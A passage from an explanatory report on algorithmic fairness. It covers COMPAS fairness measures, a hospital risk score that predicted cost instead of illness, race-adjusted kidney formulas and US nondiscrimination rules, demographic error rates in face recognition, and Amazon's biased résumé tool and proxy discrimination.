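For COMPAS, the left-hand side is about 45 percentage points and the right-hand side about 3.5. Separate cut-offs for each race could therefore, in principle, have avoided most of the disparity on these two measures, but they would have raised legal difficulties and lost predictive parity.

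The same paper proves that no finite list of fairness measures can certify a system as fair. Each measure compares one average between the groups, and groups can match on every average on the list while differing in some other way. The proof applies a very high standard, since it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. In practice the remaining difference may be tiny, and on the COMPAS data it became too small to measure after two well-chosen comparisons.

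### Small groups

All these measures are estimates, and for small groups they can be badly wrong. The false positive rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants comes from 1,795 people and has a margin of error of about 2 points. With 20 people, the margin would be about 22 points. ProPublica estimated that the odds of a medium or high score were four times as high for Native American defendants as for otherwise similar white defendants. But the data included so few Native American defendants that they are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds 18 times as high.

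Auditors often compare a measured gap with a fixed limit, such as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to group size. For large groups, a Wald test divides the gap by its margin of uncertainty to see whether chance could explain it. For small groups, Bayesian inference gives a range of plausible gaps. The method also reports the smallest disparity an auditor could detect with the available data. A clean result does not rule out smaller disparities, because there are too few data to detect them.

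Combining attributes, such as race and sex, makes this worse. Black women are a smaller group than Black people or women, so estimates for them are less certain. Bell and colleagues also show that splitting groups can widen the largest gap in base rates and never narrows it. A wider gap leaves fewer ways to satisfy several measures together.

### How researchers judge such scores now

COMPAS is one of several similar tools; Makhlouf and colleagues also list the PSA and SAVRY. The Broward data on COMPAS remain a standard test for new fairness methods in 2026. Researchers have not agreed on one correct measure, and much recent advice is to choose according to how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive there jails someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative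 rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets with one cut-off. The same score can need different measures in different uses. US federal probation officers, for example, use a risk score to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, so the people who lose out are those the score wrongly rates as safe.

Public opinion may not favour equality on any single measure. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems that served two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about how well separate models worked for each group, but when they learned that such models worked better for one group, they tended to rate a system that kept the difference as fairer. Recruitment was mostly through a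 university's computing department, graduate residences and data science groups on LinkedIn. The survey also concerned diagnosis, and people who face detention because of a score might answer differently.

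## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The dispute over COMPAS never settled how badly arrest records misstate crime, because nobody observed the crimes. Hospitals keep better records, so Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could compare a commercial risk score with patients' diagnoses, test results and bills in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and traced the gap to the choice of cost instead of illness as the target variable.

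American health systems use such scores to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses, closer follow-up and easier access to appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. Industry estimates suggest that health systems apply such scores to roughly 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider referring those above the 55th.

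### What the hospital's records showed

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers could examine the score without the manufacturer's code because the hospital was a customer, and its files held the insurance claims that went into the score, the score itself, and what happened to each patient over the following year. The inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. The manufacturer had deliberately left out race.

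At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses can reflect how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

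The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected who got places on the programme. They swapped the healthiest white patient above the cut-off with the sickest Black patient below it if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

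### Why an accurate cost prediction understates need

The score predicted each patient's costs for the next year about equally well for both races. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost about $35,500 on average and white patients about $34,100. The score therefore had the property that COMPAS's defenders relied on, calibration, but for cost rather than illness.

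Cost depends on both how ill people are and how much care they get. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of fairness measures, lists distrust of the health-care system and direct racial discrimination among the barriers that keep Black Americans' health spending down. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They also had less planned surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

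Suppose two women each have four chronic conditions. The first sees specialists regularly and fills all her prescriptions, which costs $3,000 a year per condition, or $12,000. The second cannot easily take time off work, and doctors have dismissed her symptoms before, so she goes less often. Her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $9,600. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the figures $12,000 and $9,600. If the hospital offers places to everyone at $12,000 or above, it selects the first woman and passes over the second. The number of conditions a patient needs in order to qualify is

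conditions needed = cut-off ÷ spending per condition,

which is four for the first woman and five for the second.

The model in this example doesn't need either woman's race as an input, because her past bills are enough. The second woman's bill accurately records cost, but it is a biased label for illness because it understates how ill she is.

### What happened when the researchers changed the target

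The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs and differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays that better care might prevent, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

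| Model's target | Share of all patients' total cost | Share of all avoidable cost | Share of all active conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own target best, but the differences in performance are modest. The model trained on conditions finds almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost, and it nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

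That 26.7 per cent is lower than the better-known figure of 46.5 per cent, which came from a simulation. The simulation swapped patients using illnesses already in their records for that year, while a working model has to predict them. It also kept swapping until no gap remained at the margin. The 26.7 per cent is probably a better guide to what a hospital could achieve just by choosing a different target.

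The original study came from a single hospital. The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a score that combined predictions of cost and health, this excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This result comes from historical records, so it does not show how many Black patients later received more care.

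### Is the number of illnesses the right target?

Total cost is a poor target even if a hospital or insurer runs the programme to save money, because much of that cost cannot be avoided. A planned hip replacement, for example, is expensive, and extra nursing will not prevent it. The patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for more of the money that the programme could save, and more of them were Black.

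A more serious difficulty is that the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most. A patient with seven conditions may be too ill for a nurse's phone calls to change much, while the calls might help one with two poorly controlled conditions avoid a stroke. Ideally the hospital would rank patients by how much the programme would improve their health, but its records can't show this because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. The hospital could estimate the improvement by offering places to some eligible patients at random and comparing their results with those of the rest, but this is slow and means turning away people who seem to need help.

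Counting conditions is also crude, because mild asthma counts as much as heart failure unless someone assigns weights. A condition enters the count only after a doctor diagnoses it. If the barriers that lower Black patients' spending also delay their diagnoses, the new label has some of the old bias, and the true gap in illness is larger than the one the researchers measured. The laboratory results are a partial check, but they exist only for people whose doctors ordered tests.

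Even a perfect label would affect only who is invited to the care programme. In the study, doctors made the final choice for many patients and corrected only a small part of the disparity. A patient who could not take time off work to see a specialist may not be able to attend the programme either.

Total cost is still a poor measure of need. But a hospital that predicts health instead has to make several further choices, each of which can favour some patients over others.

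### Formulas that used race openly

Some medical formulas, by contrast, use the patient's race as an input. The best-known example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same kidney function.

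A higher eGFR means healthier kidneys. If two patients of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the formula gives 18 for the one who is not Black, it gives 20.9 for the Black patient. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, so only the first patient qualifies. The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (2025) states in its letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* that the adjusted formula has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. The office suggests switching to a newer formula that does not use race.

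Here, unlike with the cost score, removing race from the inputs does change the result, but it also reduces accuracy for patients who aren't Black. The developers of the 2021 replacement compared both formulas with direct measurements. The old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by about 4 units (millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size) and was nearly right for everyone else. The new one underestimated Black patients' kidney function by about 4 units and overestimated everyone else's by about the same amount. For Black patients, the underestimate tends to bring referral forward, whereas the old overestimate tended to delay it.

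The two cases together show that "remove race" is a poor general rule. Removing race was a reasonable remedy for the kidney formula, but a hospital that applied the rule to the cost score would have found no race variable and might have concluded that the score was safe.

### What US rules require of hospitals

The main American rule on such tools has a similar weakness. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a regulation that applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210*, an archive copy of the relevant part, contains three duties. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations

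- must not discriminate through the use of these tools;
- must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability;
- must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. What counts as reasonable depends on the organisation. In its letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It suggests, but does not require, reading the medical literature, asking vendors which inputs their tools use, and testing whether a tool's output varies with those inputs.

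The duty to look for risky tools therefore depends on their inputs, but the fault in the cost score was in its target. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, noted soon after publication that the rule did not directly address implicit bias. Read literally, the rule still covers the cost score because the score used age and sex. A hospital that identifies a tool for that reason has to consider the risk of discrimination from its use. But the letter says that age is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation, so a hospital could easily check only the age variable.

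The letter also covers tools that don't take race as an input. One example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger. It can read too high in patients with darker skin, which can delay their treatment. The office recommends that hospitals train staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble. That advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a duty that begins with a search for race variables.

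It is uncertain whether HHS will enforce the rule. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned its members that the department's intentions had become less clear after a reorganisation and the removal of compliance material from the web. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling did not affect the section on decision tools, and a Federal Register notice (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force.

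A change to a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may matter more for a case like the cost score. Title VI also forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS used to apply it to disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, this leaves individuals with almost no recourse under Title VI for disparate impact, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they cannot sue over it themselves (*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, 2026).

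The change applies only to Title VI, so the wording of the rule on decision tools stays the same. But if HHS came to read Section 1557 as it now reads Title VI, a hospital could use a tool like the cost score without breaking the ban, because the manufacturer left race out on purpose and nobody has shown that it meant to disadvantage Black patients. HHS did not address that question when it announced the change. It also plans a new Section 1557 regulation, which appeared on the federal agenda in July 2026 without a published text. The Center for Reproductive Rights expects the regulation to deal with sex discrimination (*Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026).

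There is less evidence on what hospitals do. A January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a national survey from 2023, before the duties took effect. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and tests for bias vary. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed a test that compared predicted with actual cost for each race. To find the fault, a hospital has to compare patients of different races who have the same score on something the model was not trained to predict, such as blood pressure.

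## Face recognition: who is missing from the training and test images

The hospital's risk score failed because its label, cost, was a poor measure of illness. Developers of face recognition seldom have that problem, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. But they often lack enough photographs of some groups to train and test the software. Underrepresentation often does less harm than biased labels, but its effects in face recognition are large.

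### What the software does with a face

Debates about face recognition often confuse three tasks that fail in different ways. Classification assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, without identifying the person. One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport. One-to-many identification compares a photograph of an unknown person with every picture in a database, as when police search custody photographs for a face from a security camera.

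For verification and identification, the software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. The operator chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. A false match is a pair of photographs of different people that reaches the threshold, and a miss is a pair of the same person that falls short of it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each developer uses its own scale, so a score of 0.98 doesn't mean a 98 per cent chance that the match is right.

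### Gender Shades and the faces that tests left out

The best-known study of missing faces concerned classification. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them a mix of skin colours and nearly as many women as men. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into a lighter and a darker half. The table shows the share of each group that the products misclassified in spring 2017:

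| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Earlier benchmarks would have hidden most of these errors. In IJB-A, a US government collection intended to be geographically diverse, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. At the error rates in the table, a test on that mix of people would have given Microsoft an overall error of 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3, and IBM 5.1 per cent instead of 12.1. Because of this evaluation bias, a company could have tested its product honestly and seen little wrong.

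Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately, as these were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that skin colour can correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data, so it may not itself be the cause. The companies did not disclose their training data, so the study is stronger evidence about who was missing from the test images than about who was missing from the training images.

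Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Face++ and 17.0 per cent for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The companies named in the first study seem to have improved their products because of the publicity. They also knew the benchmark by then, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other photographs. The 2017 figures are now out of date, and they did not measure how well software identifies people.

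### Why one threshold produces unequal false matches

Suppose that similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average is 20 in group A and 25 in group B, because the software was trained on few faces from group B and is worse at telling them apart. The operator sets the match threshold at 60 for everyone, which is 4 standard deviations above group A's average but only 3.5 above group B's. The software therefore wrongly matches about 1 pair in 32,000 in group A and 1 in 4,300 in group B, a rate about seven times as high.

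Raising the threshold to 65 would lower group B's false match rate to 1 in 32,000, but the software would miss more true matches in both groups. A separate threshold for each group is rarely practical because, as NIST notes, a system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

### What NIST has measured since 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. They were also higher for women, old people and children. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap for East Asian faces, which suggests that training images affect error rates. NIST reported at the time that the one-to-many algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most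 accurate.

Software has since become far more accurate. In *Face Recognition*, a 2026 talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, ten algorithms searched for his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. They found it even when searching with a later picture in which he had turned his head 90 degrees.

Large differences between groups remain. Grother gives false match rates for an Innovatrics algorithm at a single threshold that should produce about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. NIST's guide, updated in December 2025, adds rates for women of about 1 in 200 for Kenyans aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerians over 65. All these pictures were good frontal portraits.

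Differences in error rates between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. In NIST's one-to-many tests on a database of about 350,000 people from four regions, one algorithm's false match rate for West African women was about 60 times that for eastern European women, and another's was about 4 times. Leading algorithms still generally have uneven errors, with much larger differences in false matches than in misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that compares one-to-one algorithms, therefore lists the ratio between the worst and best of 50 groups, defined by region, age and sex, alongside overall accuracy.

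### How a large database multiplies false matches

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that such ratios exaggerate the problem. In one example from the 2019 tests, the false match rate was 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, but still only one comparison in a thousand. That is reassuring for somebody unlocking a phone. A police search makes a comparison with every picture in the database, and each one is another chance of a false match. If the person is not in a database of N pictures, the probability of at least one false match is

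1 − (1 − false match rate)^N,

which is close to N × the false match rate when that product is small. With the association's figures, a search among 1,000 pictures of Black women would produce a false match 63 per cent of the time. A search among 1,000 pictures of white men would do so 10 per cent of the time.

NIST gives an example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database returns somebody else 18 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for a man, although women make up only a fifth of the pictures. This calculation does not apply to every product, since some algorithms adjust their scores to keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows.

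### The British police database

British police forces search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the search software for the Home Office (the interior ministry), which released the findings in December 2025. When the person was not in the database, the software still returned a match 5.5 per cent of the time for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people, according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

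How often a match is wrong also depends on what share of the suspects are in the database. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black suspects, of whom 100 are in the database, and the software finds 95 of them. It also returns a match for about 50 of the 900 who are not in the database, so about a third of its matches are wrong. For 1,000 white suspects, again with 100 in the database, it returns 95 correct matches and, on average, less than one wrong one. An officer who has mostly searched for white suspects would have good reason to trust the software, but would then trust it too much when searching for Black suspects.

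The Home Office had received draft results in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs then raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent. Those figures do not separate correct leads from false ones, so they do not show how many correct leads investigators lost under the stricter threshold.

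In December 2025 the minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the government had "already taken action", as Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025) records. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact. The Home Office plans to replace the software with an algorithm from the company Idemia, which the laboratory has also tested. The Home Office says that police can use the new algorithm at settings where performance does not differ significantly between groups. The benefit depends largely on whether forces keep to those settings, and they have already abandoned a stricter threshold once.

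### From a camera image to an arrest

A false match leads to an arrest only if people act on it. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill traced the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). A state police examiner used a still of the thief from security video to search 49 million photographs, and the candidates included Williams's driving-licence picture. The examiner warned in the report that the result was neither an identification nor grounds for arrest. Detectives then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams. Officers arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours before prosecutors dropped the case.

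The line-up added little to the evidence from the face search. The software had searched millions of faces for somebody who resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing photographs with the same video was likely to choose Williams too. Checking where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have been an independent test. His lawyer said the police never asked him for an alibi before the arrest.

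Similar cases continue, even where police rules forbid relying on a match alone. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that department policy treated matches only as leads. In his lawsuit, Osorio accuses the detective of failing to verify his identity. A federal judge let the suit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated match.

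The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the carjacking suspect was not. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Neither count can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has a full record of searches and some defendants never learn that a search led to their arrest.

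### Would more diverse photographs solve the problem?

More varied training images help. NIST attributes uneven false match rates to developers who neither train on diverse faces nor train their algorithms to equalise those rates. Some developers have narrowed the gap since 2019. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its algorithm ranked in the top tier for fairness in false positives and first in most accuracy tests in NIST's latest results.

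Better training does less to prevent errors caused by bad photographs. Cameras that underexpose dark skin or are at the wrong angle for tall people cause extra misses. Very low resolution can also cause false matches. Grother shows a 32 by 24 pixel image that produced a high score against a different person. NIST finds that poor images may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm.

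Many police searches use no similarity threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight people are innocent of that crime and only an investigation can clear them, even if the system was trained on more diverse images.

Who is in the database affects who is wrongly matched, even if the false match rate is the same for everyone. In a city with 900,000 residents in group A and 100,000 in group B, past policing might have put 70,000 people from A and 30,000 from B in the database. That is about 8 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. Only people in the database can be wrongly matched, so residents of B are almost four times as likely as residents of A to be wrongly matched in a search for a suspect from their own group.

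Operators also decide where to use the technology. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, and in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using it in its shops for five years. According to the commission's complaint, about 80 per cent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. The system produced thousands of false matches. Even if every match had been correct, it would still have caught returning shoplifters mainly in the neighbourhoods where the company chose to install it.

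## Amazon's résumé tool: biased examples and proxies for sex

Unlike a face recognition model, a hiring model has no correct answers to learn from. A company knows whom it chose in the past but not who would have done the job best, and a model trained on those choices can copy the prejudices behind them. The best-known example is a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants.

### What Reuters reported

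Most of what outsiders know about the tool comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article that relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Amazon began the work in 2014 and gave it to a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The models looked for about 50,000 terms and learned from résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

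By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the tool was not rating men and women neutrally for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured applicants who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

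The engineers changed the programs so that these terms no longer affected the score, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other ways of sorting applicants that were just as discriminatory. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and gave almost random results.

It is unclear whether the tool affected any real applicants. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The two accounts are consistent only if looking at a recommendation does not count as evaluating a candidate.

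Amazon did not disclose the models, the training data, the size of the penalties or the number of people the tool rated, and the sources did not name the two colleges. The most important missing fact is the target variable, the outcome the models were trained to predict. Dastin reports that they learned from patterns in old résumés but does not say what that outcome was.

### How past hiring can turn a word into a penalty

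A shortage of women among past applicants does not by itself explain the penalty. Suppose a company received 800 résumés from men and 200 from women, and hired 10 per cent of each. Nothing in that data would lead a model trained to predict who was hired to mark down the word "women's", because applicants who used it were hired at the same rate as everyone else. If the company hired 10 per cent of the men but only 5 per cent of the women, applicants who used the word would have had half the men's chance of being hired, and the model would learn to penalise it.

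The penalty could also arise without any unfair decision. Suppose the company trains a model to find people whose résumés resemble those of its current engineers, 80 per cent of whom are men, and uses it to search a population that is half women. The word "women's" is rarer in the engineers' résumés than in that population's, so the model scores résumés containing it as poorer matches.

Commentators have assumed two different accounts of how the tool learned, and the published facts are consistent with either. The ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* describes the tool as searching for résumés that look like earlier ones, which it says is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, write that the tool learned from hiring data in which men were more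 likely to get the job.

If the labels were past hiring decisions, ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault, and the labels would have been hard to correct. As Barocas notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), someone would have to work out what a fair recruiter would have decided about each person, and the rejected applicants may have differed from the accepted ones in more than their sex.

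### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Researchers call leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". It fails when other inputs together reveal the attribute, even if each reveals little on its own.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of a school that used to admit only boys and later became mixed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, half of them women, and 200 of them went to this school:

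| | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the school | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Over 50 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Went to the school and over 50 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

Either clue alone predicts sex only slightly better than a coin toss. Together they identify 60 men with certainty, because everyone over 50 who went to the school attended when it admitted only boys. A developer who checked the inputs one at a time would have found nothing alarming.

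Résumés contain many more clues than this. If ten words on a résumé each appear 1.5 times as often on men's résumés as on women's, and they occur independently, the odds that a man wrote it are 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98 per cent.

To measure how well a set of inputs reveals an attribute, researchers train a model to predict the attribute from them and report its AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the attribute a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. For example, if a model scores how likely people are to be male and gives two men 0.9 and 0.6 and two women 0.7 and 0.2, the man scores higher in three of the four possible man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

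Parasurama and Sedoc did this with 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They paired men with women who had similar experience, education and skills, so that a model could not simply infer sex from occupation. A model based only on which words appeared reached an AUC of 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered this to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies made no further difference. A more capable language model reached 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Its most predictive words included "ballet", "scout" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college.

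An average such as AUC can miss a clue that identifies only a few people. The names of two women's colleges, for example, are strong clues to the sex of their graduates but don't appear on most applicants' résumés. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) simulated a feature that applied to 1 per cent of people. Of those, 92 per cent belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population, yet the feature's AUC was only 0.51. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore recommends testing each value or range of an input separately.

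### Race in medical images

Developers can read a résumé and look for suspicious words, but even experts may not know what to look for in a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the researchers tested a model on X-rays from a different collection.

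The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, hardly affected the result. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still did well after filtering had removed so much structure that radiologists could not tell the images were X-rays. The researchers could not remove the signal because they never isolated it.

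Other kinds of medical data give mixed results. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other known differences between the groups of patients. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, models predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart, but they relied mainly on body fat and image artefacts around it. Cropping the images tightly lowered the accuracy, so in this case developers can remove some of the information that reveals race.

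A model can have access to a proxy without relying on it. Weerts and colleagues call access "proxy capacity" and reliance "proxy use". *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* illustrates the difference with breast X-rays. A model trained to predict race had an AUC of 0.95, while models trained to measure breast density and then adapted to predict race had an AUC of only about 0.8. The density models had evidently kept some of the information about race and discarded much of it.

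Ferrara proposes a test for proxy use. An auditor records how much each input raised or lowered each person's score, then trains a second model to guess the person's protected attribute from those amounts. If the guesses are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. The different treatment might still be legitimate, for example if the score rewards a qualification that the job requires and that more men than women have.

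### Which faults do the most damage?

Amazon's tool may have combined three faults: too few women in the data, biased labels and proxies for sex. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured how much each fault matters by deliberately adding faults to data. They used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, all popular in fairness research. One of the tabular datasets, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

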